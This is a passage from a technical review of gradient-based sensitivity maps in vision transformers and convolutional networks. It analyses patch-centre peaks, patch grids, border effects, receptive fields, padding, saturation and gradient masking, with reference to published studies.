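Before training, the weights are random, and nothing favours the centre of a patch. With independent, normally distributed weights and vectors of 768 entries, the summed squared length of a pixel's three columns varies by only about 3% from one pixel to the next. The sensitivities can vary more if the output depends on few directions, for example by about 26% with ten equally strong ones. An untrained model may therefore have a visible grid, with the same random texture in each patch, but it should have no systematic peak at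 the centre.

Deng and Zhou report that the centre peak develops during training. They trained a vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights and a cap on the size of the training gradient. The map's value at the centre pixel of a patch gradually rose above the values at the edges. This is the best evidence that the model learns the peak rather than starting with it. They call the experiments preliminary and don't state how many models they trained.

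The peak developed whether the patch embedding was a convolution or a fully connected layer. The two compute the same function when every patch uses the same fully connected layer, so the comparison doesn't test a different kind of embedding, though it does make a quirk of one software implementation a less likely cause.

Deng and Zhou also write that the pattern persists under other training methods, but in the same paragraph they show examples of vision transformers trained to have different maps. Both can be true if most training methods produce a centre peak and some don't. Deng and Zhou don't say which method led to which map, though the examples at least show that the architecture allows other patterns.

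This leaves the question of why training should favour the centre. For one image, the gradient of the training loss with respect to column w_u is x_u h, the pixel value times the loss gradient at the patch vector. Training programs usually crop photographs at random, so over many images the pixel values at all 256 positions have nearly the same distribution. Central pixels therefore differ from edge pixels in their neighbours, not in their own values. A central pixel has all its near neighbours in the same patch, while an edge pixel has some in another. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that a vision transformer always processes the 256 pixels of a patch jointly, whereas information from outside the patch can arrive only through self-attention.

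One possible explanation is that the embedding learns to detect small details, such as corners, and pixels near a patch's edge can be part of fewer of them. If a detail is 5 pixels wide, it fits in 12 places along a row of 16 pixels. The outermost pixel at each end belongs to only one of these places, while pixels 4 to 11, counted from 0, belong to five each. In two dimensions, a corner pixel belongs to one place and a central pixel to 25. If the embedding gave equal weight to details in all these places, the map would have an evenly bright center and a darker rim 4 pixels wide.

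*Grid2Matrix* (2026) provides indirect support. It tests how well the contents of grid cells can be recovered from the output of a frozen vision encoder with 16 by 16 pixel patches. Every image is 512 by 512 pixels, so a 32 by 32 grid puts exactly one cell in each patch. A 48 by 48 grid fits one and a half cells along each side of a patch, so patch boundaries split some cells. Cells well inside a patch tended to be recovered more accurately than split cells. This fits the idea that patch boundaries disrupt small details, but recovering a cell's contents isn't the same as measuring a gradient.

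Another possible explanation involves the penalty on large weights and the smoothness of photographs. The penalty shrinks weights least along the directions in which pixel values vary most. In a row of 16 pixels where neighbours have a correlation of 0.95 and correlation falls off exponentially with distance, the direction of greatest variation is a shallow arch, about 15% lower at the ends than in the middle. In a square patch built from two such arches, a corner pixel has about half the squared weight of a central one.

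But the direction with the next most variation in a row passes through zero in the middle and is largest near the ends. A layer that used both directions equally would make the ends brighter than the middle, so this explanation works only if the first direction dominates. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the main components of their learned embedding filters resemble basis functions for the fine structure of a patch, which suggests that the layer uses many directions.

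Pictures of learned filters don't settle which explanation is right either. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows the patch-embedding weights of ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also starts by cutting the image into patches. Some filters are Gabor-like (stripes that fade out towards the sides), others are coloured blobs or rough edge detectors, and some look like noise. The Gabor-like filters would favour the centre of a patch only if their stripes were there. The width of the embedding may also matter. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021), the filters picked up more fine detail as the number of embedding entries available for pixel information grew.

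Deng and Zhou's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but training otherwise identical models with patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels could. A rim caused by small details should stay about the same width in pixels, while an arch should stretch with the patch. Training the same models with and without the weight penalty would directly test the penalty's role.

### Patch boundaries in other gradient maps

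Several other studies found patch structure in gradients, but none of them confirms the centre peak.

The oldest evidence comes from adversarial examples. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) computed changes of at most one grey level per pixel, in eight steps of an eighth of a grey level each. The patterns clearly followed the patch boundaries for vision transformers but were less coherent for ResNets. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the patterns show where the change switches direction but little about the gradient's size.

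The formula w_u·h predicts a break at the patch boundary even without a centre peak. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a boundary have columns from opposite edges of the patch, and their patches have different h. Inside a patch, neighbouring pixels share h, and their columns are similar if the filters are smooth.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that, compared with ResNets, their vision transformers did relatively worse against a single-step gradient attack than against the eight-step attack. They think this is probably because the large linear embedding makes a single gradient correspond to a pattern coordinated over a larger region. This fits the formula, in which one vector h sets the gradients of all 768 values in a patch, but they did not test the explanation by replacing the embedding.

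*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* presents maps whose values often look uniform within a patch. The paper attributes this to the gradient flowing through the patch embedding independently for each patch, which limits the map's resolution to the patch size. The maps come from models fine-tuned on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and average the results for 20 noisy copies of each image.

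This can't be the whole explanation. The gradient w_u·h is uniform within a patch only if h has the same dot product with every column of W. In the study's base-sized model, W has 768 rows and 768 columns. If W is invertible, any pattern of gradients within the patch can be produced by some h, including a single bright pixel. The uniform look is therefore a property of these trained models or of the maps, not a necessary result of the embedding.

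Another difference is that the maps show how a training image's pixels affect the similarity between two gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, rather than how they affect a logit. For the patch embedding, the weight gradient contains the pixel values themselves, as in x_u h above, so differentiating it with respect to x_u adds a term that an ordinary input gradient doesn't have. This could be one reason the maps differ from Deng and Zhou's.

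Wróbel and colleagues attribute the grids in their gradients to both attention and the patch embedding. In their examples, SmoothGrad maps show patch grids for three supervised models with the same patch size but different training. They also report pronounced grids in maps of a model trained with DINO, which needs no labels. A single training recipe is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Their result concerns the grid as a whole and doesn't show whether the centre or the edge of a patch is brighter.

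Some experiments with larger changes to the image do not test the centre peak, although they appear to. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) placed adversarial squares of 16 by 16 pixels on the input of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Squares that exactly covered one patch raised the loss much more than squares centred on the point where four patches meet. Both kinds of square cover each of the 256 positions within a patch exactly once, the second kind across four patches, so a centre peak alone would not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that all the changes in an aligned square act on the same patch vector. The difference didn't appear in the same way in a DeiT-S trained on adversarial examples, which is further evidence that the effect of the patch grid depends on training.

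The same averaging over positions may explain why *SI-Score* (2021) found no evidence of a grid in vision transformers. *SI-Score* tested how accuracy depends on an object's location in the picture, with four object positions per patch in each direction. An object usually covers many pixels at every position within a patch, so differences between single pixels could largely even out when the whole object moves.

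### The map of a Swin Transformer

The Swin Transformer's patches are only 4 by 4 pixels, so a patch pattern should repeat every four pixels. Deng and Zhou found this repetition in their CIFAR-10 map of Swin-Base, and again report higher values in the centre of the patches than around it. The map's highest value was at (108, 209).

The pixel (108, 209) is on the edge of its 4 by 4 patch, not at the centre. Its offset within the patch is (0, 1), because 108 is a multiple of 4 and 209 is one more than a multiple of 4. This counts from 0, as Deng and Zhou do when they call (7, 7) the centre of a 16 by 16 patch. If the coordinates counted from 1, the pixel would be in a corner.

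A maximum is a weak finding because it is the most extreme of 224 × 224 = 50,176 values, all of which contain random error. If every pixel were equally sensitive and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest value would still be about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. In an absolute map of 1,000 images with an error of 2.4% per pixel, some pixel would therefore appear about 10% more sensitive than average by chance. With a new set of images, the maximum would almost certainly be at a different pixel.

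Even if the pixels differ in sensitivity, the highest measured value overestimates its pixel's sensitivity. If the true sensitivities are normally distributed and vary as much as the errors do, then on average half of the highest value's excess over the mean is error.

The location of the maximum is also evidence about the centre peak. Only 4 of the 16 positions in a Swin patch are central, so without a pattern, the maximum would fall on an edge position three times out of four. If central pixels were 10% more sensitive than edge pixels everywhere and the errors were 2.4%, it would almost certainly fall on a central one. The pixel at (108, 209) also has a higher value than the four central pixels of its own patch, which an unusually sensitive patch with the normal pattern couldn't explain. Either random error outweighed the pattern there, or this patch has a different pattern.

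Averaging over all 3,136 patches, as with ConvNeXt's windows, would be much more informative because it could reveal a centre peak of well under 1% and would protect against choosing a pixel by chance.

In Swin, attention windows and patch merging can produce regular patterns, as patch size does. Each window contains 7 by 7 patches, so it is 28 pixels wide, and C may depend on where a patch lies in its window. When the network merges patches in groups of 2 by 2, it applies separate weights to each of the four, which can add periods of 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

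In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight vision models, using 1,000 photographs. On Swin, the gradient-based methods showed a fine texture aligned with the windows. They report this as a visual observation, not a measurement.

A grid can also come from how the map is displayed. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last feature maps, produces only 7 by 7 values for Swin. Enlarging these to 224 by 224 pixels leaves blocks 32 pixels wide, and the same blocks appear in models without shifted windows. Input gradients don't need to be enlarged this way.

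Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images directly to the model's input size turns each original pixel into a block 7 pixels wide. The borders of these blocks line up with the 4-pixel patches in the same way every 28 pixels, which is also the width of an attention window. A 28-pixel pattern in this map could therefore come from the enlarged images or from the windows. Photographs that need no enlargement would remove this ambiguity.

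### Other ways to embed the image

If the patch embedding shapes the pattern, changing the embedding should change the sensitivity map. Researchers have tried many replacements, mostly to improve accuracy or stabilize training, and the gradient formula predicts how some of them would affect the map.

*Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) replaces the patch embedding with a stack of 3 by 3 convolutions with stride 2, called a convolutional stem. It takes four such layers to shrink the image by a factor of 16. Their windows overlap unevenly, and counting the routes from each pixel along a row to the outputs gives

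5, 4, 7, 3, 8, 5, 7, 2, 7, 5, 8, 3, 7, 4, 5, 1

repeating every 16 pixels. Over the whole image, the counts range from 1 to 64. The stem thus removes the separate weights for each of the 256 positions but introduces the kind of overlap that causes grids in convolutional networks, with the same period as the old patches. The counts are high at positions 4 and 10 and low at position 7, near the middle, so they don't predict a centre peak.

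Other stems combine both causes. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) uses a stem that starts with convolutions but still ends in a linear projection, with an 8 by 8 kernel instead of 16 by 16. Each of the 64 kernel positions has its own weights, so a pattern with a period of 16 image pixels can remain, although the earlier convolutions may blur it.

*Simple, Effective and General* (2023), a paper on matching ground-level and aerial pictures of a place, embeds images with six 3 by 3 convolutions. It argues that ordinary patches lose information at their boundaries and that overlapping regions preserve it. If so, switching to overlapping regions should make the model relatively more sensitive to pixels near the old patch boundaries. Comparing sensitivity maps of the same model with each kind of embedding would test this.

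The hMLP stem from *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) would allow a cleaner comparison, because it changes the embedding without letting information cross between the 16 by 16 patches. It builds each patch vector from smaller squares in several steps, with nonlinear functions between them. In a base-sized model, it adds 0.8% to the computation, compared with 7.5% for a convolutional stem, and is about as accurate with ordinary supervised training. Its map could repeat at the spacing of the smaller squares as well as that of the patches. If the centre peak remained, that would show that the peak requires neither overlap between patches nor a single linear layer.

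Wróbel and colleagues' experiments with B-cos vision transformers provide the best available comparison of models with and without a convolutional stem. They arranged four images of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and measured how much of a map's positive total fell on the image of the class being explained. For the B-cos models' own explanations, this share was 79.7% without the stem and 87.7% with it. For the gradient multiplied by the input, the stem made practically no difference (55.7% without it and 55.4% with it). These shares are weak evidence about the patch pattern itself, because a map can put its total on the right image and still have a strong patch pattern within that image.

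Normalising the patches before the embedding has a different effect. *Dual PatchNorm* (2023) adds layer normalisation both before and after the patch embedding. The step before it subtracts the mean of the patch's pixel values, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ_u and shift to each value. Let x̂_u be the normalised pixel value and a_u = γ_u w_u·h. The gradient is then

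gradient at u = (a_u − mean(a) − x̂_u × mean(a x̂))/σ

where the means run over all the values in the patch. These gradients always add up to zero within a patch, because brightening every value equally no longer changes the output. They also depend on contrast. If a patch of sky has σ = 0.02 and a patch of grass has σ = 0.2, the same a and x̂ give gradients ten times as large in the sky. A sensitivity map of such a model would depend partly on where smooth areas tend to lie in the photographs, and the column lengths of W would no longer be a reliable check.

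The most radical change is to make every pixel its own patch, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* does. The embedding then has only three columns, one for each colour, and every pixel uses the same three, so the embedding can't produce a grid. Any difference between positions in the map would have to come from h, which can vary across the image because each position has its own position embedding.

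## Differences between the centre and the border of the image

The grids in convolutional networks and vision transformers repeat every few pixels, but sensitivity can also change slowly across the whole image, so that it differs between the centre and the border. Deng and Zhou report that in their vision transformer maps made from photographs, patches at the edge influenced the prediction more than patches in the middle, although the main object is often in the middle. They think self-attention may be the cause, because it passes information across the whole image, but they don't test this. They also don't say how large the difference is or whether it appears with noise images.

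The observation is surprising because central objects should make an absolute map brightest in the middle, even if the model treats all positions alike. A signed map is harder to predict, because the border could be brighter if gradients on objects cancel more completely across pictures than those on the background.

Self-attention gives border and central patches equally direct routes to the output, but that alone predicts equal influence rather than greater influence at the border. If every patch spreads its attention evenly over all 196 patches, each receives the same total. If patches attend more to their neighbours, border patches receive less. For example, suppose each patch in a row of five divides its attention equally among itself and its immediate neighbours. The first patch receives 1/2 from itself and 1/3 from the second, or about 0.83 in total, while the middle patch receives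 3 × 1/3 = 1.

A bright border therefore needs a further cause. It could come from the learned position embeddings, or from the way transformers use the background. *FFNet* (Yun, Lee and Ro, 2024) examined the small networks that process each patch vector in a base-sized vision transformer. Units linked to a particular class responded to the object and its surroundings, but also to background areas with little information. Most of the border is background. If such responses raise the gradients there, the bright border comes partly from the photographs, and a map made from noise images would not have one.

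### Attacks on one patch position at a time

Gu and colleagues studied the effect of position by attacking one 16 by 16 patch at a time. They replaced the patch with random noise, then adjusted the noise for up to 10,000 steps to raise the loss. Each step could change a pixel value by 2, and the noise could take any value from 0 to 255. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified the picture.

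DeiT-small, a vision transformer, and a ResNet-50 trained in exactly the same way had similar accuracy on ImageNet (79.85% and 78.79%). In attacks on pictures that both models classified correctly, a single patch fooled DeiT-small in 61.5% of cases and ResNet-50 in 30.6%.

Gu and colleagues describe the success rates as similar across positions for the transformers and clustered at the centre for the ResNets. Because ImageNet objects are mostly central, they also attacked a ResNet-18 on pictures with the main object in a corner, and the even smaller DeiT-tiny on pictures with the object in the exact centre. The supplement to the conference version, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, gives the success rate for each of the 196 positions. Averaging parts of these grids gives:

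| Model and pictures | Outermost ring of patches | Next ring in | Central 4 by 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary pictures | 27.3% | 25.1% | 42.2% |
| DeiT-small, ordinary pictures | 61.7% | 56.9% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-18, objects in corners | 44.4% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| DeiT-tiny, objects in the centre | 72.5% | 70.3% | 76.6% |

DeiT-small's success rate also peaks in the centre, where it is 11 points higher than in the outermost ring, compared with 15 points for ResNet-50. The models differ more when the rates are compared as ratios, 1.18 for DeiT-small and 1.54 for ResNet-50. But a rate that starts at 62% has less room to rise proportionally than one that starts at 27%, so odds are a fairer measure. The odds of success are 1.6 times as high in the centre for DeiT-small and 1.9 times as high for ResNet-50. The transformer's success rate varies less between centre and border,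 but the difference between the models is smaller than the words "similar" and "center-clustered" suggest.

In all four grids, the outermost ring has a higher success rate than the ring next to it. Gu and colleagues average each result over about 19,600 pictures, which suggests about 100 for each position. The random error is then about 5 points for one position but less than 1 point for a whole ring, so the difference of almost 5 points in DeiT-small is probably real. The effect is similar to the bright border that Deng and Zhou saw, but weaker. The higher success rate in the outermost ring also appears in the ResNets, so self-attention can't be its only cause.

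Gu and colleagues conclude from the corner pictures that the ResNet's centre peak comes from its architecture, not from the data. The experiment shows that the position of the objects in the test pictures isn't the sole cause. But the network was trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to favour the centre from the training photographs. Gu and colleagues also tested each special set of pictures on only one kind of model, so these sets don't allow a direct comparison between the two kinds.

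For the transformers, Gu and colleagues suggest that success is similar everywhere because each patch interacts equally with all the others, regardless of position. Position still mattered to some extent when they moved a finished adversarial patch within the picture. On DeiT-small, it succeeded in 8.4% of cases when moved by 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered the neighbouring patch, and in 4.3% when moved by 32 pixels. On DeiT-tiny, the figures were 29.2% and 18.2%. The decline with distance could come from the position embeddings, but the moved patch also covers a different part of the picture.

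### Why the map and the attacks can differ

Deng and Zhou measured something different from Gu and colleagues, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A sensitivity map averages the slopes for tiny changes over many pictures, whereas an attack can choose all 768 values of a patch for one picture and move them far beyond the range in which the slope is a good guide. Gu and colleagues found that a successful patch draws the transformer's attention to itself, which need not be visible in the gradient of the unchanged picture.

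Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so they can hide differences in sensitivity between positions. With three adversarial patches, the attack fooled DeiT-small in 99.9% of cases, so the rates at different positions could barely differ. With one patch, the rate was 61.5%, which leaves more room for differences, but the grid may still understate how much the model's sensitivity varies by position.

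The difference may also come from the models. Deng and Zhou don't say which vision transformers their border observation covers. An absolute map of DeiT-small could be made from the pictures that Gu and colleagues attacked. Averaging the map within each patch would give 196 values to compare with the 196 success rates. If the map were brighter at the border, the difference would have to come from the size or type of change, since the model and pictures would be the same.

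### The effective receptive field

Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels matter more to a ResNet because they can affect more of its neurons. The effective receptive field, the region that measurably affects one chosen feature, can make this idea precise. Luo, Li and colleagues introduced the term in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017, having appeared at a conference in 2016). They compute the field by setting the gradient to 1 at the central feature of the last layer and to 0 at all the others, then backpropagating to the pixels.

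The shape is easiest to derive for a single row of pixels and a network without nonlinear functions, in which every kernel weight is 1 and every stride is 1. Each pixel's gradient is then the number of routes from that pixel to the chosen feature. With four layers of 2-wide kernels, these numbers are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. A central pixel has many routes, while the outermost pixel has only one. As the number of layers grows, the numbers approach a bell curve, for the same reason that the sum of many dice does. For n layers with kernels of width k, its standard deviation in pixels is

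√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 20 layers of 3-wide kernels, the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the total gradient lies within a span of 15 pixels, although the feature can respond to 41. With 80 layers, the span is 29 pixels and the theoretical field is 161. The effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers while the theoretical field grows linearly, so a deeper network uses a smaller share of its theoretical field.

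If the weights are random with mean zero, the expected gradient is zero everywhere, but its variance has the same bell shape. Averaging over many random networks would therefore produce the bell in a map of squared gradients but not in a map of signed gradients.

Training makes the effective receptive field wider. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide to label every part of street scenes. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter at the start of training to almost 150 at the end.

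An effective receptive field is centred on the chosen feature by construction. Choosing a feature in the corner moves the bright area to the corner. The field therefore shows how far information travels to reach one feature, but not whether the model's final output depends more on the middle of the picture than on its border.

A map of the final output combines many such fields. A ResNet averages its last 7 by 7 feature maps before computing the logits, so the gradient of a logit is a sum of gradients from 49 grid positions, each with its own centre. These fields overlap from all sides in the middle of the image, but only from one side at the border. The output map can therefore have a dim border even if the network gives all 49 positions the same weight, provided that the contributions don't cancel. Wider fields make the dim area wider. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' explanation and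 doesn't require the network to have learned anything about where objects are.

### Receptive fields in transformers

In 2023, Kim and colleagues compared the effective receptive fields of ResNets and vision transformers. The ResNets had bell-shaped fields, as in the 2021 study. In the transformers, most of the gradient was in the target patch, and among the other patches, nearby ones contributed more than distant ones. Swin had a wider field, which they attribute to the parts of its design that exchange information between neighbouring patches.

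Raghu and colleagues made similar maps for each layer, using absolute gradients from 32 images. In ResNets, the receptive field grew gradually from layer to layer and stayed local. In vision transformers, it became much more global about halfway through the network, but the central patch remained prominent. They attribute this prominence to the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry a patch's own information forward. When they took the gradient of an attention layer's output before this addition, the field depended far less on the central patch.

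A transformer has to learn to prefer nearby patches, which it does through its position embeddings. When Kim and colleagues replaced the embeddings of trained models with random values and left the other weights unchanged, neighbouring patches contributed no more than distant ones. The trained preference therefore depends on the embeddings, but the experiment doesn't show that they are its only cause, because the other weights were trained with the old embeddings and may not work properly with random ones.

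Some models in the study use relative position embeddings, which add a learned number to the attention score of each pair of patches, based on the distance and direction between them. Adding b to a score multiplies the attention weight by e^b before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, so b = 1 makes it 2.7 times as large before rescaling. Kim and colleagues fitted a bell curve to these learned numbers in each layer of a base-sized model. In nine of the first ten layers, the curve had a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 patches and explained more than 80% of the variation in the numbers. It explained almost none of the variation in the last two layers.

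Relative embeddings don't directly tell the model that a patch is at the border, because they give the same distance and direction the same number everywhere in the image. The original vision transformer has a separate vector for each position, so it can treat border patches as a group, and there is some evidence that it does. Raghu and colleagues compared the final vector at each position with the input patches. Vectors in the middle were most similar to the patch at their own position, but vectors at the edge were also similar to other patches along the edge.

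The effect of training is also visible in much smaller models. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers with four to six layers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before birth. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, divided into patches of 8 by 8. Receptive fields stayed nearly the same size from layer to layer in untrained models but grew in trained ones, and the growth was larger with more training images.

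The flat result for untrained models is expected because their queries and keys are random. Attention weights are therefore nearly equal at all distances, and each layer adds a little from every patch to what the residual connection carries forward. Kim and colleagues likewise found no difference between the fields of an untrained base-sized model and an untrained large one, but after training the large model had the wider field. Pandey and colleagues used no photographs, so their models can't show how central objects affect learning. Both studies start from central features, so neither gives direct evidence about the bright border in a map of the final output.

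A network can have a wide receptive field without self-attention. FFNet replaces attention with convolutions whose kernels are mostly 7 pixels wide, and Yun and colleagues report an effective receptive field comparable to that of global self-attention. FFNet is therefore a useful test of Deng and Zhou's explanation. If the reach of self-attention makes the border bright, a convolutional network with similar reach should have a bright border too, unless its padding counteracts the effect.

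### How zero padding affects the border

Zero padding affects the gradients near the border in at least two ways. One is that border pixels lie under fewer kernel positions. With a 3-wide kernel, a stride of 1 and one zero at each end, most pixels in a row lie in three windows, but the first and last lie in only two. Over several layers, the loss accumulates and spreads inwards. If all weights are 1 and the gradient is 1 at every output, the gradients from the border inwards are:

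- 2, 3, 3, 3 after one layer
- 5, 8, 9, 9 after two layers
- 13, 22, 26, 27 after three layers

After three layers, the first pixel has 13/27 = 48% of the gradient of a pixel far from the border. In a two-dimensional image, a corner pixel has 0.48² = 23%.

Large kernels on small grids make this effect stronger. ConvNeXt's last layers apply 7 by 7 kernels to a 7 by 7 grid, so only the window at the central position contains no padding. At each corner, the window contains 16 real values and 33 zeros.

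The padding zeros also give the network information about position. Suppose a uniform grey row has the value 0.6 and the kernel is (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the left neighbour from the right one. The output is 0 in the middle of the row, because the neighbours are equal. It is 0.6 at the left end, where the left neighbour is a padding zero, and −0.6 at the right end. A ReLU then passes the gradient at the left end and blocks it at the right end. Later layers can carry these differences in output further into the image.

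Border pixels fall in fewer windows, which tends to make the border dimmer, but the network's response to the padded zeros can make it brighter or dimmer, depending on the weights. The effect of padding can therefore differ between convolutional networks. A standard vision transformer with 16 by 16 patches has no padding, because 14 patches fit exactly across 224 pixels.

With a stride of 2, padding can also make opposite sides of the picture unequal. In a ResNet's first layer, the window at position j is centred on pixel 2j, counting from 0. The max pooling and the three later layers with stride 2 have the same arrangement, so column j of the final 7 by 7 grid is centred on pixel 32j. The seven centres run from 0 to 192 and average 96, but the middle of the picture is at 111.5, so the grid is 15.5 pixels too far to the left, and likewise too far up. If every column had a bell-shaped field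 with a standard deviation of 40 pixels, and all contributions added without cancelling, the gradient would be 66% of its central value at the left edge and 35% at the right edge.

The success rates Gu and colleagues report partly fit this prediction. In the grid for ResNet-50, the first column averages 31.9% and the last 21.5%. For ResNet-18 on the corner pictures, the figures are 49.9% and 38.4%. DeiT-small, which has no padding, shows hardly any difference (60.8% and 62.2%). The first row also averages higher than the last in both ResNets, but by only about 4 points. In ResNet-50, the lower half of the grid averages slightly higher than the upper half, which the prediction doesn't explain. Photographs often have sky at the top and objects further down, so their content may partly hide a vertical effect.

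### Shifting the content within the frame

To separate the model's own preferences from those of the photographs, one can move each photograph within the frame and make the sensitivity map again. A preference of the model for certain positions stays where it is, while an effect of the content moves with the content. As a rough approximation, let m(p) be the model's sensitivity at position p in the frame, and c(q) the effect of the content that was originally at position q. After a shift by t, the content at p is the content that was at p − t, so

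average of |g| at p ≈ m(p) × c(p − t)

If the shifts move every part of the photograph to every position equally often, the average of c is the same at every position, so any remaining difference between positions comes from m.

For example, suppose a row is divided into three equal parts and the model is 20% more sensitive in the two outer ones, so m is 1.2, 1 and 1.2. The object is always in the middle and doubles the gradient there, so c is 1, 2 and 1. The ordinary map is then 1.2, 2 and 1.2, and the model appears more sensitive in the centre. With all three shifts, c averages 4/3 at every position, so the map is 1.6, 1.33 and 1.6, which has the correct ratio of 1.2. If Deng and Zhou's map is absolute, the central objects in their photographs may have hidden part of the model's greater sensitivity at the border.

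The simplest way to shift a picture is to let pixels that leave the frame on one side re-enter on the opposite side. For a vision transformer, the shifts should be multiples of 16 pixels, so that every pixel keeps its place within a patch and the patch pattern doesn't interfere. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 versions of each photograph. For a ResNet, multiples of 32 pixels preserve the alignment with all five layers of stride 2 and give 49 versions. The program should differentiate the logit of the same class in every version, so that a change in the top-scoring class isn't mixed up with the effect of position.

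Shifting in this way creates a seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet, and a model may respond strongly to it. Over all 14 horizontal shifts, a patch in the middle of the frame touches a vertical seam twice, but a patch in the first or last column only once. Leaving out the patches next to a seam removes most of this problem. Cutting the frame from different parts of a larger photograph avoids the seam, but new content then enters with each shift, so the average of c is no longer exactly the same at every position.

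Testing for differences between left and right takes only two versions of each photograph, the original and its mirror image. If the average sensitivity is lower on the right side of the frame for both versions, the photographs can't be the cause. This comparison would test the effect of the uneven padding in ResNets with little computation.

The corner pictures that Gu and colleagues used serve a similar purpose, but they are different photographs from the ordinary ones, so the objects may also differ in size or type. Shifting the photographs keeps the objects the same, but it doesn't show whether a model's preference comes from its architecture or from central objects in its training data. That would also require maps of the untrained network and of a copy trained on shifted photographs. A dim border in the untrained ResNet would point to the architecture, including its padding. A bright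 border that a transformer develops when trained on ordinary photographs but not on shifted ones would point to the training data.

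## Whether the map predicts the effect of real changes

The patterns within patches and across the image concern very small changes. A camera pixel stuck at white can differ from its true value by up to 255 grey levels. A sensitivity map would still be useful for such a large change if the pixels with the steepest average slopes also had the largest effects, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

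### Where the output levels off

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, yet reducing x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as "the flattening of the model's output around the input".

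Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a steeper version, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 4x), is more convenient here. It levels off at x = 0.25.

| Original value | New value | Slope at the original value | Predicted change in output | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

In the first row, the gradient is zero, so the predicted effect is zero, but the change has the largest effect the pixel can have. In the second, the gradient is steep, and the predicted effect is sixteen times the true one. The third prediction is exact because the whole change lies on the sloping part.

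Averaging over many pictures helps only partly. Suppose the pixel's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the pictures then have a slope of 4 and the rest have a slope of 0, so the absolute map shows 1. A second pixel has a constant slope of 0.5, so the map shows 0.5. Turning the first pixel black lowers the output by 0.875 on average, compared with 0.25 for the second, so the map ranks them correctly. But turning the first pixel white raises the output by only 0.125 on average, compared with 0.25 for the second, so the map ranks them incorrectly for that change.

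"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) proposes integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from a baseline picture to the actual one. For the original function between 0 and 2, the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. If only one pixel changes along the path, the result is exact, but running the model on the two endpoints gives the same answer with less computation. If all the pixels change together, their contributions add up to the total change in the output, but one pixel's contribution may not equal the effect of changing that pixel alone.

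Another remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of each picture, as SmoothGrad does, because some copies land on the sloping part. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. At x = 0.5 in the steeper function, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average slope of only 0.02, while 0.3 gives 0.81. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) analyses this dependence for averages of squared gradients and proposes choosing the noise scale separately for each pixel, so that the average recovers as much information about the classifier as possible.

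In a real network, the slope changes whenever a pixel change switches a ReLU on or off. A vision transformer's patch embedding is linear, so the patch vector moves in exact proportion to a pixel's change. The response can start to level off at the next step, because the model normalises each vector before self-attention. In a simplified example, the change adds h at right angles to a vector of length 1, and the model then rescales the result to length 1. The new component is h/√(1 + h²). For h = 0.1 this is 0.10, as the slope at h = 0 predicts, but for h = 3 it is 0.95, while the slope predicts 3. A single pixel is only one of 256 in its patch, so changing it alone may move the vector too little for the response to level off.

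### Gradient masking

Some models have gradients that are misleading even for fairly small changes. Defences against adversarial examples are said to cause gradient masking when they leave no useful gradients for finding such examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identifies three ways this happens: the gradients can be missing or wrong, vary randomly from run to run, or become extremely large or small. For example, if a model first rounds every pixel to one of eight grey levels, the slope is zero almost everywhere and a sensitivity map would be black, but changing a pixel's original value by 40 grey levels still changes the rounded value. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that masking can be unintentional, and that masked models are often still vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

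An absolute map could also make the opposite error and be bright where larger changes do little. This could happen where the loss surface has spikes, because their steep slopes soon reverse. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that one defended model had a very "spiky" loss surface with many local minima, which became much smoother when the random preprocessing was held fixed. Summing over more pictures corrects neither error. Masking is mainly a concern for models with a defence against attacks, and there is no particular reason to suspect it in the ordinary classifiers that Kim and colleagues or Deng and Zhou mapped.

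### How far one gradient reaches

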